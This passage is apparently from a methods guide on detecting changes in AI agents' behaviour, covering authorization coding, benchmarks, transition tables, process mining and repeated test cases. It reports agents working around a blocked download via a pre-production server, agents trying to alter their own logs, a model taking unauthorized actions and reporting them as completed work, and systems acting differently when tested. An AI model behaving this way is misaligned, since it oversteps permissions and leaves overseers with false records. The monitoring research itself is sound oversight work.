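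A coder would classify the agent's first requests for statistics as permitted outright, and the instructions it ran on the server as refused and then attempted another way. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat a denial followed by a different attempt as a warning sign.

That is a sensible trigger for a review, but a second attempt isn't always a violation. An agent that can't open a portal might find the same figures in a published report. The coder has to decide whether the refusal covered the information or only one way of getting it. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) describes a harder case from an investigation by the research group Transluce. The main website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare blocked an agent from downloading a file, and the agent fetched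 it from a pre-production server, used to test a site before release. The file was public, but the server was presumably not meant for visitors. "Another route" seems the better category, though a reasonable coder could disagree. The coding rules should settle such cases before anyone starts counting.

Better evidence can also change an action's category. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agent's interactions with three other websites, including the institute's, "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The magazine later reported in a timeline that the agent had tried and failed to access non-public data from the institute before turning to Medicare.

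One incident can't show that an agent has changed. OpenAI found this one almost two months later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The published accounts don't include the number of times agents in those runs met a refusal and stopped. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate how common the behaviour is or whether it has become more common.

### Choosing the denominator

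A count of unapproved actions is easy to misread for the same reason. Suppose the refund agent's workload grows:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that needed approval | 200 | 400 |
| Actions for which the agent asked | 190 | 380 |
| Actions it took without asking | 10 | 20 |
| Rate of asking | 95% | 95% |

Unapproved actions have doubled, but the agent is as likely to ask for approval as before, so the increase isn't evidence that its criterion has changed. The count still matters to the shop, which has twice as many unapproved refunds to check.

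The reverse can happen in a quiet month. If only 100 actions need approval and the agent asks for it on 90 of them, the number of unapproved actions is still 10, but the rate of asking has dropped to 90%. A chi-squared test comparing that month with the first gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the shop couldn't rule out chance. To detect a fall from 95% to 90% four times out of five, it would need about 435 actions that require approval in each period. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a month may still take a long time to reach that number if few of those decisions require approval.

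The count in each category needs to be divided by the number of opportunities for that kind of action. For attempts by another route, this is the number of refusals. If staff become stricter and refuse 60 requests instead of 20, an agent that works around one refusal in ten will do so six times instead of twice.

The agent can also change the denominator. Suppose 400 customers ask for refunds above €200. The agent asks a colleague about 342, refunds 18 without asking, and splits the other 40 into smaller payments that need no approval. If the coder looks at one payment at a time, only 360 actions needed approval, and the agent asked about 95% of them. But it asked about only 85.5% of the original 400 requests. The denominator should therefore come from the customers' requests, not the actions the agent chose.

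### When the permission rules change

The same action can move to another category when someone rewrites the rules. Suppose that, besides the 200 refunds above €200, the agent issues 300 refunds a month between €100 and €200. The shop lowers the limit to €100 but forgets to update the agent's instructions. The next month, the same requests come in and the agent handles them the same way. Now 500 actions need approval and the agent asks for it on 190, so the rate of asking has fallen from 95% to 38%, and unapproved actions have risen from 10 to 310.

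Raising the limit has the opposite effect. If only 40 of the original 200 refunds exceed the new limit, and the agent still asks about 95% of them, unapproved actions fall from 10 to 2. A manager might credit the agent with an improvement that came entirely from the new limit.

The analyst can correct for this by coding both months under both sets of rules. In the example with the lower limit, the agent asks for approval for 95% of the actions that need it under the old rules and 38% of those that need it under the new rules. These rates are the same in both months, so the agent has not changed. This coding requires a log that records the amounts and the permissions in force at the time.

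If the shop updates the instructions, the agent should start asking about the smaller refunds too. At its usual rate, it would ask about 475 actions instead of 190. Its policy would have changed, since it would be asking in cases where it used to go ahead, but its criterion may still be to ask when the rules require it. To test that criterion, the analyst should judge each month's actions by the rules in force that month. Coding both months under one set of rules tests whether the agent would treat the same refund the same way.

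Permissions can also expand without anyone deciding that they should. Arora warns that as an agent gains access to more tools and systems, its powers can grow without anyone checking whether they still suit its original task. A monitoring system, Arora said, "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," so a coder who treats everything the agent can technically do as permitted will find few violations, even if the agent does far more than its operator intended.

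### Coding error

Even with clear rules, coders make mistakes. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are unauthorized, and a coding program catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the authorized ones. It flags 90 of the 100 unauthorized actions and 198 of the 9,900 authorized ones, so the measured rate is about 2.9%.

Now the program's false-positive rate rises to 3%, perhaps because its provider has updated the language model behind it. The program still flags the same 90 violations, but it now also flags 297 authorized actions, so the measured rate is about 3.9%. With 10,000 actions in each period, the chi-squared statistic is about 15 and p is about 0.0001. The difference is real, but the change in the program caused it. If the program had stayed the same and the agent had doubled its unauthorized actions, the measured rate would have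 risen by almost as much, to about 3.8%.

An analyst who knows the program's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the first period this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. If the analyst doesn't notice that the false-positive rate has risen and uses 2% again, the second period appears to have a true rate of 2.1%.

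Small errors in the assumed false-positive rate change the corrected rate a great deal. Suppose a person checks 500 authorized actions and finds that the program wrongly flagged 10. The estimated false-positive rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.6%. Over that range, the corrected rate for the first period falls from 2.1% to below zero.

It is usually better to rerun one fixed version of the coding program on both periods. People should also check a random sample of flagged and unflagged actions from each period, without knowing which period an action comes from. A fixed program can still give misleading results if the caseload shifts towards cases it codes badly, and the human check may reveal this.

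Violations can also disappear from the record if an agent edits its logs. The Indian Express reported that an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that roughly a fifth of those agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions. Coders should therefore work from logs that the agent can't edit, such as the payment company's records for refunds.

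### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

A benchmark avoids some of these problems because its designers decide in advance what the agent may do. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, present the Authorization Drift Benchmark, a set of 648 simulated tasks released in November 2026. "Drift" here means crossing a boundary during one task, not changing over months. The benchmark has four boundaries:

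- **Data:** the agent reads information beyond what it may access for the task.
- **Tool:** the agent uses a tool or capability beyond those it may use.
- **Scope:** the agent goes beyond what the user requested.
- **Time:** the agent saves information, schedules follow-ups or carries on after the task should have ended.

Each task is meant to have a permitted way to finish it and a tempting shortcut. In one, a user asks for a poll to schedule a meeting, wants it closed after four people have voted, and asks for the winning time. Three tool calls are enough, but the agent can also look up the voters' profiles or send calendar invitations. No one tells it to do either, but ordinary data that the tools return contains hints, such as a field that recommends an invitation. Of 40 runs by ten models, 19 included at least one violation. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the poll,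 took three unauthorized actions, and listed the invitations as completed work in its final message.

Some users might have welcomed the invitations. The benchmark counts them as a violation because a careful professional would have checked first. That standard is reasonable, but the user never stated it.

Cao and colleagues ran 13 models and evaluated 25,207 trajectories, which are records of the steps in one attempt at a task. They detected violations with a fixed rule. Each task has a list of forbidden tool calls, and a run counts as a violation if the tool's name and the listed arguments match. A separate language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. These are the results for five of the models:

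| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with a violation | Tasks with a violation in at least one run | Runs that completed the task without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 72.9% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 66.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 35.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 25.1% |

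The six most capable models each completed more than 90% of runs and had violation rates between 0.43 and 0.61. Across all 13 models, those that completed more tasks also tended to commit more violations. But the models come from five families and differ in training. Once Cao and colleagues accounted for family and subject area, a successful run was hardly more likely to contain a violation than a failed one, so capability itself may not be the cause.

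The table also shows why a low violation rate can be misleading. Llama-4-Maverick rarely crossed a boundary, but it also rarely finished a task. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that separates planning from execution, its violation rate fell from 60.5% to 7.7%, but its completion rate also fell, from 92.5% to 24.4%. An operator who sees unauthorized actions decline should check that the agent is still completing its tasks.

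The violation rate also depends on whether it is counted by run or by task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed a violation in 57.1% of runs, but 66.2% of tasks had a violation in at least one of their four runs. Running each task more times would raise the second figure even if the model did not change. Likewise, a shop's count of customers with at least one unapproved refund would rise if customers began returning more items.

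Cao and colleagues also report that 86% of the tasks they analysed had at least one successful run without a violation. This is good evidence that most of the tasks don't force an agent to break the rules, but it doesn't mean that compliance was easy. Eight models together attempted each task up to 32 times. If every attempt had a 6% chance of a compliant success, 32 attempts would still produce at least one about 86% of the time. On average, 34% of the attempts at a task actually succeeded without a violation. Models never completed 54 of the 89 tasks that had no compliant success, and they completed the other 35 only with a violation.

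Coding error affects the benchmark as well. The rule misses any violation that the designers didn't list, which may make inventive models look better than they are. One person audited 20 tasks and found that some entries lacked a required argument, so the rule could also match harmless calls. The auditor judged the permitted path sound in only 14 of the 20 tasks.

In a separate exercise, three language models judged whether the first violation in each of 600 runs had helped with the task. They agreed 92.4% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.045 on a scale where 1 is perfect. High raw agreement is weak evidence of reliability when almost every label is the same, because two coders who each flagged 1% of actions at random would agree on about 98% of them. Kappa can also be low for good coders in this situation, and an alternative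 index gave 0.92. Operators who test their own coders should therefore measure agreement on the rare category.

The benchmark measures how often models cross boundaries under temptation. It doesn't measure whether they change over time, and its rates don't apply to ordinary use. To pass the automatic quality check, a task had to tempt two trial models into at least two violations in eight runs. The designers revised tasks that failed and sent those that still failed after three rounds to human reviewers. One of the trial models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may help explain why it has the highest violation rate. If the refund agent skips approval 5% of the time, it may not be more careful than these models, because most refund requests offer no comparable shortcut.

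## Changes in the order of actions

Suppose the refund agent has always verified a customer's identity before paying, but by the autumn it pays first in half of its tasks. It still does each thing once per task, so the counts are the same in both periods and a chi-squared test on them gives a statistic of exactly zero. Authorization categories don't reveal the change either if the shop's rules require both steps but don't specify their order. However, the probability that a task starts with verification has fallen from 1 to 0.5. This matters to the shop because verifying identity after paying can't prevent a payment to an impostor.

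### Transition tables

An analyst can capture order by counting how often each step follows another. With 20 tasks in each period, the agent's history looks like this:

| Current step | Next step | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of task | Verify | 20 | 10 |
| Start of task | Pay | 0 | 10 |
| Verify | Pay | 20 | 10 |
| Verify | End of task | 0 | 10 |
| Pay | End of task | 20 | 10 |
| Pay | Verify | 0 | 10 |

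Dividing each count by the total for its current step gives a transition probability. If the next step depends only on the current one, the process is a Markov chain, and these probabilities describe it completely.

Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived tests of whether transition probabilities stay constant. The likelihood-ratio test compares two descriptions of the data. One uses a single transition table for both periods, and the other gives each period its own. The statistic measures how much better the separate tables fit:

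G² = 2 Σ O · ln(O/E)

Here O is an observed count and E is the count that the shared table predicts. Of the 40 tasks, 30 open with verification, so the shared table predicts 15 verifications and 5 payments at the start of each period's tasks. The first two rows therefore give

G² = 2 × (20 ln(20/15) + 10 ln(10/15) + 10 ln(10/5)) ≈ 17.3

With one degree of freedom, p is about 0.00003. Twenty tasks per period are plenty for a change this large.

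In a full table, the degrees of freedom for each current step equal its number of possible next steps minus one. The analyst should leave out transitions that can't happen. *Temporal microstructure of dyadic social behavior during relationship formation in mice*, for example, coded behaviour so that no action could follow itself, and reduced the degrees of freedom to match.

Adding up all six rows for the refund agent gives a G² of 51.8 with three degrees of freedom, but this counts the same evidence three times. Once the agent has chosen its first step, the rest of the task follows automatically, so the analyst should test only the first step. A Markov chain with the autumn probabilities would produce "verify, pay, end" in only one task in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and it would sometimes pay the same customer twice. The real agent produces that sequence half the time and never pays twice,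 so its next step depends on more than the current one. For longer tasks, Anderson and Goodman also give a test of whether a chain needs a longer memory, and a permutation test that shuffles whole tasks between periods avoids assuming that each step depends only on the one before.

Some agents run for weeks without clear breaks between tasks, so the analyst has one long record instead of many short ones. *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains* (Billingsley, 1961) surveys the mathematics for this situation.

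A transition table also mixes the agent's choices with the responses of its surroundings. If the shop's identity service starts to time out and the agent tries again after each timeout, as it always has, "verify" will follow "verify" far more often, although the agent's policy is the same. Econometricians treat choices and responses separately. In *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples* (2020), the null hypothesis covers both the probability of each action in a given state and the probability of the next state after that action, so a change in either could cause a rejection. If the log records "verified" and "timed out" as different results, the analyst can compare what the agent does after each.

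### Longer runs of actions

Pairs of steps can miss a change as well. Suppose the agent marks 100 refund requests as suspicious and 100 as clear, and writes a summary of every request before it acts. In the spring, it escalates all the suspicious ones and pays all the clear ones. In the autumn, it escalates half of each group and pays the other half:

| Run of three actions | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
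| Mark clear, summarise, pay | 100 | 50 |
| Mark clear, summarise, escalate | 0 | 50 |
| Mark suspicious, summarise, pay | 0 | 50 |
| Mark suspicious, summarise, escalate | 100 | 50 |

The agent has stopped using its own fraud check, but the counts of action pairs are unchanged. "Summarise" still follows each mark 100 times, and payment and escalation still follow "summarise" 100 times each. The change appears only in runs of three actions. A run of n consecutive actions is called an n-gram, and an analyst can compare n-gram counts between periods with the same tests used for single actions.

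What people do next can also depend on several of their earlier actions. Puspitasari, Moriyama and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Individual Health Topic Familiarity on Activity Patterns*, recorded 40 people as they looked up health information online, and coded what they did into 18 types of activity. Of the models the researchers compared, one based on runs of five activities described the searches best. The most common transitions between activities were the same whether or not people knew the topic, but the next most common differed, with p below 0.001. That p-value is probably too small, because the same 40 people produced all 4,595 activities.

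### How much data sequences need

With m types of action, there are mⁿ possible runs of length n:

| Types of action | Pairs | Runs of three | Runs of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 42 | 1,764 | 74,088 | 130,691,232 |

The chi-squared approximation usually needs an expected count of about five in each cell. If an agent used 20 tools and every sequence of three actions were equally common, the analyst would need 40,000 sequences in each period, or 5,000 tasks of ten actions each.

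Real agents use only some of the possible transitions between actions. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) drew transition graphs from twelve public datasets of agent runs, each with between 6 and 42 types of action. The graph for one coding agent, which had 24 types of action, contained only 51 of 600 possible transitions. They calculated that about 693 runs are enough to see all 51 at least once with 95% probability, if each occurs in at least 1% of runs. Estimating how often the agent makes a rare transition takes more runs.

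Their results also show that too much detail can make a model's predictions worse. They measured how well different models predicted an agent's next action, using the average surprise in bits, where lower is better. A model that ignored order scored 2.44. The transition graph, which uses only the previous action, scored 0.93. An older algorithm that kept hundreds to tens of thousands of states scored 3.40, worse than ignoring order, because most of its states had too few observations.

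Analysts usually group actions to reduce the number of possible sequences. Sorting 20 tools into lookups, checks, payments and messages, for example, cuts the possible sequences of three actions from 8,000 to 64. Grouping hides any switch between actions in the same group, so an identity check shouldn't share a group with a quick check of the postal address.

A single question often works better than a complete table. For the refund agent, the analyst can calculate the share of payments with no identity check before them, which rises from 0 in 20 to 10 in 20. This measure needs little data, and an order lookup between the check and the payment doesn't affect it, though it would break up the pair "verify, pay". But the analyst has to choose the question before looking at the results, for the same reason as when testing many categories.

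### Edit distance

Edit distance compares whole sequences. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. "Look up, verify, pay, notify" becomes "look up, pay, verify, notify" with two substitutions, so the distance is 2. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different), which in this example gives 2/4 = 0.5.

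*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses it to measure how consistently an agent performs the same task across several runs. The paper scores the frequencies of actions separately from their order, then averages the two scores. If each task contained only "verify" and "pay", the refund agent's autumn score would be 1 for frequencies and 0.5 for order. The average of 0.75 understates the change in order, so an analyst looking for changes should keep the two scores separate.

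Comparing periods takes one more step, because an unchanged agent also varies. The average distance between a spring task and an autumn task is 0.5, but it would also be 0.5 if the agent had mixed the two orders equally all along. The analyst can subtract the variation within each period:

change = 2·d(spring, autumn) − d(spring, spring) − d(autumn, autumn)

Each d is the average distance between two different tasks from the periods in brackets. The value for the refund agent is 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. It would be zero for an agent that had always mixed the two orders. A permutation test can then show how likely a value at least that large would be by chance.

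The distance doesn't measure the consequences of a change. Swapping two harmless lookups counts as two edits, while leaving out the identity check counts as one. An operator can give some edits more weight, but then the result depends on the choice of weights.

Entropy, a related summary, measures how spread out behaviour is. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes calculating it for single actions, for tools and for whole sequences. In the two-step example, action entropy stays at 1 bit, while sequence entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit as the agent goes from one order to two equally common ones. If the agent then started to pay first every time, sequence entropy would fall back to 0, and a chart of it would look as if the agent had returned to its original order.

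### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* proposed the Agent Stability Index in January 2026. The index combines twelve measures into one score. Three compare the agent's use of tools: a chi-squared statistic for how often it uses each tool, Levenshtein distance for the order of its tool calls, and Kullback–Leibler divergence for the values it passes to them. The other nine cover consistency of responses, coordination between agents, and signs of problems such as new kinds of error. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the method raises an alarm if the index drops below 0.75 in three successive windows of 50 interactions.

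The three tool measures make up a quarter of the index, so the order of tool calls makes up about 8%. If that measure fell from 1 to 0 and the others stayed at 1, the index would still be about 0.92. Even if all three tool measures fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold, so an operator should watch the components separately. The baseline is also very short. If an agent uses a tool in 10 of its first 20 interactions, the 95% confidence interval for its usual rate runs from about 30% to 70%.

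The paper's headline figures, including a fall in task success from 87% to 51% among agents that drift, come from 847 simulated workflows. The simulation's settings also determined which answers were correct. The figures therefore show what the simulation's assumptions imply, and are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much drift harms them.

### Process mining

Companies have long had a similar problem with their employees. A firm may have a written procedure for paying invoices, but staff often do the steps in a different order. Process mining reconstructs the actual workflow from logs that record each activity with its case number and time. Conformance checking then replays each case against a model of the workflow and flags the steps that don't fit.

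The model can come from the shop's rules or from the spring logs. Under a rule-based model, every payment before verification is a deviation, even if the agent has worked that way since its first day. Under a log-based model, any new behaviour is a deviation, even if the rules allow it. Only the log-based model shows directly that behaviour has changed, but with a rule-based model the analyst can still compare how often the agent breaks the rules in each period.

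Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied process mining to 290 runs in which a small team of agents worked out the same sum. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the calculations, but in most runs it did them itself. In some runs, the calculator agent also used a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the sum contained none. To separate intended variation from accidents, the researchers asked a language model to find an instruction in the agents' specification that would explain a given branch in the workflow.

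All this variation in the experiment came from one unchanged system with one input, so a baseline built from too few runs can miss normal behavior. Fournier and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a rare branch at least once. For a branch that the agents take 1% of the time, the formula gives 299 runs, so even 290 runs could leave a normal path out of the baseline and make it look new later.

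The standard algorithms can also fail on agent logs. Cho and colleagues found that they often produce "flower models", which allow almost any action to follow any other, so almost nothing counts as a deviation. Their own, stricter graphs rejected at least 99.9% of sequences with shuffled steps on all eight datasets of real runs with recorded outcomes. When only one step was deleted, the graphs rejected between 61% and 98% of sequences, depending on the dataset. An agent that skips a check could therefore go undetected if the steps before and after the check sometimes directly follow each other in other runs.

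*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) draws the workflow graph from standard agent logs, without anyone having to label the steps by hand. It recognises each step by the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) that the step's calls share.

A graph that shows only which transitions occur can miss a change in how often they occur. Cho and colleagues built one graph from the customer-service runs of four language models, and it fitted each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the surrounding software shapes the order of actions more than the model does. This evidence is weak, because a graph built from all four models' runs should contain nearly every transition that any of them makes. Their separate graphs for each model are better evidence, because these had 80–92% of transitions in common. If Cho and colleagues are right, an operator could replace the model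 and see almost the same graph.

Cho and colleagues tried to predict which runs would fail. How well a run fitted the graph predicted failure no better than guessing, but measures of which steps a run visited and how improbable its transitions were did much better. At best, the resulting score ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time. The study did not test whether these measures can detect changes over months, but it suggests that analysts should compare transition probabilities as well as look for new transitions.

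Process mining research on detecting workflow changes distinguishes sudden changes from gradual ones. *A Conformance Checking-based Approach for Drift Detection in Business Processes* (2019) looks for sudden changes by checking cases against a model discovered from the log. Its method outperformed rival methods on 68 logs, but the logs were all synthetic, and business workflows are usually more regular than agents' behavior.

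*Gradual Drift Detection in Process Models Using Conformance Metrics* (2022) defines a gradual change as one in which two versions of a process coexist until one replaces the other. Such a change could explain the refund agent's autumn record. For example, the shop may be testing a new prompt on half of its requests, and the agent may always pay first under the new prompt and always verify first under the old one. The version field in the log would show whether this is the case. Without it, an analyst can use the approach in *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020), which compares the frequencies of distinct runs before, during and after the suspected change. If the change is gradual, the frequencies in the middle period should be a mix of those before and after.

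### Safe steps with an unsafe total

The order of actions can matter even when no rule mentions it. For example, an agent may read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to someone outside the company. Each step might be acceptable alone, but together they leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call this "safety drift" and define it as a sequence in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the whole sequence violates a safety requirement. This drift also happens within one task rather than over months.

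Dhodapkar and Pishori's system, released in March 2026, keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. These have five, four and three possible values, which makes 60 states. Twelve rules sort the states into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The grouping matters because 60 states have 3,600 possible transitions, while five levels have 25. The researchers had 2,375 observed transitions to estimate them from.

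The model is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that an agent that reaches "violated" stays there. If P is the table of transition probabilities, the probability of going from level i to a violation within h steps is the matching entry of P multiplied by itself h times:

P(violation within h steps | i) = [Pʰ]ᵢ,violated

From the mild level, the probability of a violation is 13% within one step, about 24% within two and 46% within five. Unexpectedly, the five-step figure is higher than the 30% from the critical level, because mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate table for each of four types of task, and the levels then ranked as expected. In communication tasks, the probability of a violation within five steps of the mild level was 85%. In system administration and debugging, it was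 below 5% from any level.

One study ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet several times on each of 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and kept 72 of the 357 runs for testing. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it the last three actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

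The type of task may explain most of this success. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every run of the first two types would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor used the type of task, but the methods it beat apparently did not. The experiment is therefore little evidence that following the sequence of actions helps much once the type of task is known.

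The labels can also be wrong because they depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote. An agent that removed all the confidential details before sending its email would still count as a violator. And because the system stores only the highest levels of data and tools so far, it loses some information about their order. If an agent emails a public notice, then reads a confidential file, then permanently deletes a draft, the rules classify the run as a violation, though nothing has leaked.

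Dhodapkar and Pishori also found that the next risk level depends on more than the current one. Adding the previous level to the model raised its accuracy in predicting the next one from 75.3% to 81.6%, but a monitor that used both levels caught the same share of violations. With five risk levels, about 200 runs were enough for reliable estimates. For each type of task, an operator could fit one such table per period and compare the tables with the likelihood-ratio test.

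*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the same problem during internal use of a model that can work alone for long periods. Controls that approved or blocked single actions sometimes missed where a whole sequence was heading. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence so far and can stop the session until the user has looked at it. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It didn't report detection or false-alarm rates, and a replay of known failures can't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

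This kind of monitor evaluates one session at a time. To find a change over months, an operator would have to use the same version of the monitor throughout, as with a coding program, and compare the share of sessions it stops in each period.

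## Putting the same test cases to the system again

Comparisons of ordinary records can never fully rule out a change in the mix of cases as the cause of different decisions. Reweighting can correct for features in the log, but the refund agent may also respond to a photograph that the log leaves out. An operator can avoid this problem by saving a set of requests and giving them to the agent in the spring and again in the autumn. Each request then has the same photographs, wording and account history both times, even if the log omits them. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the mix of cases can't be the reason.

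To keep a case the same, the operator has to fix the date that the agent sees, the available options and the replies from its tools. If the agent looks up the real date, for example, a lamp bought on 1 March is 33 days old in early April and more than 200 days old in October, so even an unchanged agent should answer differently. Each case should also start a new session, so that one answer can't influence the next.

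### McNemar's test

Suppose the shop has 500 test requests and, for simplicity, the agent can only approve or deny them:

| | Approved in autumn | Denied in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in spring | 266 | 34 |
| Denied in spring | 12 | 188 |

McNemar's test ignores the 454 requests that got the same answer twice. If the agent hasn't changed, a request that flips is as likely to flip one way as the other, so the 46 flips should split roughly evenly. With b flips from approve to deny and c flips from deny to approve, the statistic is

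χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 12)² / 46 ≈ 10.5

With one degree of freedom, p is about 0.001. With fewer than about 25 flips, it is safer to calculate the exact probability that a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. Here, that probability is 0.0016.

The pairing makes a large difference. Approvals fell from 300 to 278, and an ordinary chi-squared test on those totals gives a statistic of only 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.16. That test allows for the possibility that the autumn requests were weaker by chance, which pairing rules out because the requests are the same both times.

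Bowker's test extends the method to more than two actions by adding up the same quantity for every pair of actions. In the original refund example, both thresholds rose a little, which moved 3% of requests from approval to escalation and another 3% from escalation to denial. If the 500 test requests resemble the ordinary caseload and the agent applies its thresholds consistently, 15 requests shift in each of these ways and none shift back. The statistic is 15 + 15 = 30 with three degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.000001. With ordinary records, the shop needed about 2,060 decisions per season for an 80% chance of detecting the same change.

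### Random variation in the answers

Real agents are less consistent than that, and some requests will flip even if nothing has changed. The test is still valid because this random variation adds flips in both directions equally, on average. If an unchanged agent approves a certain request 70% of the time, the probability that it approves in the spring and denies in the autumn is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, and the probability of the opposite flip is 0.3 × 0.7, also 21%. The two flips are equally likely for any approval rate.

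Random variation makes real changes harder to detect. If it added 20 flips each way to the example, the split would be 54 to 32, the statistic would fall to 5.6 and p would rise to about 0.02. If it added 50 each way instead, p would be about 0.07.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel. If the agent became stricter about lamps and more lenient about coats, 23 requests might flip each way, and McNemar's statistic would be zero. To detect such a change, the operator can put each request to the agent several times in each period and compare the answers request by request:

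T = Σₓ Σₐ (autumn share of action a in case x − spring share of action a in case x)²

A permutation test then shuffles the "spring" and "autumn" labels among the answers to each request. This shows how large T would be if the agent had merely been inconsistent all along.

### Choosing the test cases

A request that the agent always approves is unlikely to reveal a small change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, work out how much more a borderline case reveals. For two options and the SoftMax rule, their result amounts to this: the strength of the evidence in one answer is proportional to

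β² · p(1 − p) · δ²

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, β measures how reliably the system chooses the higher-scoring option, and δ is a small shift in the gap between the two scores. At β = 10, the value for a case with tied options is 25δ². If one option leads by a single point, p is 0.99995 and the value is about 0.0045δ², roughly 5,500 times smaller. As β grows, the evidence from the tied case grows without limit, while the evidence from the other case approaches zero.

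Chauvin and colleagues use this to monitor language models. They send a model many random inputs, three times each, at its least random setting, and keep the inputs that produce more than one answer. Finding these inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tested. The resulting test costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that use only the model's output.

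The shop could do the same with borderline refund requests, but it must not use the answers it selected them by as the baseline. Suppose it keeps 100 requests because the agent approved them, and the agent approves such requests 70% of the time. When the shop runs them again, about 30 will flip to denial and none can flip to approval, so McNemar's test will give a false alarm. After choosing the requests, the shop needs to run them again to get a new baseline.

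A set of borderline requests also exaggerates how much a change affects customers, so the shop should keep a random sample of ordinary requests alongside it. All the test requests should look real, since some systems behave differently when they detect a test.

### Behavioural Shift Auditing

McNemar's test assumes that the operator fixes the number of cases in advance. Checking the result after every batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false alarms. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) offer a test that lets the operator check the results continually. They call the problem behavioural shift auditing.

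Their test sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. An imaginary gambler then bets on how the two scores will differ. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b is the score of the baseline model's answer, b′ is the score of the current model's answer, and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which model. It never sees the current answers before it bets on them.

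In the refund agent example, an approval scores 1 and a denial scores 0, ε is zero, and a fixed bet of φ(1) = 0.1 and φ(0) = −0.1 replaces the neural network. Each flip from approve to deny multiplies the wealth by 1.2, each flip from deny to approve multiplies it by 0.8, and a repeated answer leaves it unchanged. After 34 flips from approve to deny and 12 from deny to approve, the wealth is 1.2³⁴ × 0.8¹² ≈ 34.

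If the agent hadn't changed, the two kinds of flip would be equally likely, and the gambler's expected wealth would stay at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 would then be at most 5%. The operator can therefore check as often as they like and raise an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. A wealth of 34 is above this threshold, so it is enough for an alarm.

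The tolerance reduces the gambler's wealth at every prompt. At ε = 0.0038, it divides the wealth by about 6.7 over 500 prompts, which leaves the gambler with 5, too little to raise an alarm. The change is larger than the tolerance, so the wealth would still grow on average, but the alarm would come after about 925 prompts instead of about 425. The false-alarm guarantee still applies to changes within the tolerance.

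Richter and colleagues first tested the method with no tolerance. They took three small language models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and removed their safety training in stages, saving ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected nearly 80% of changes even in the Llama versions closest to the original. When they compared each model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

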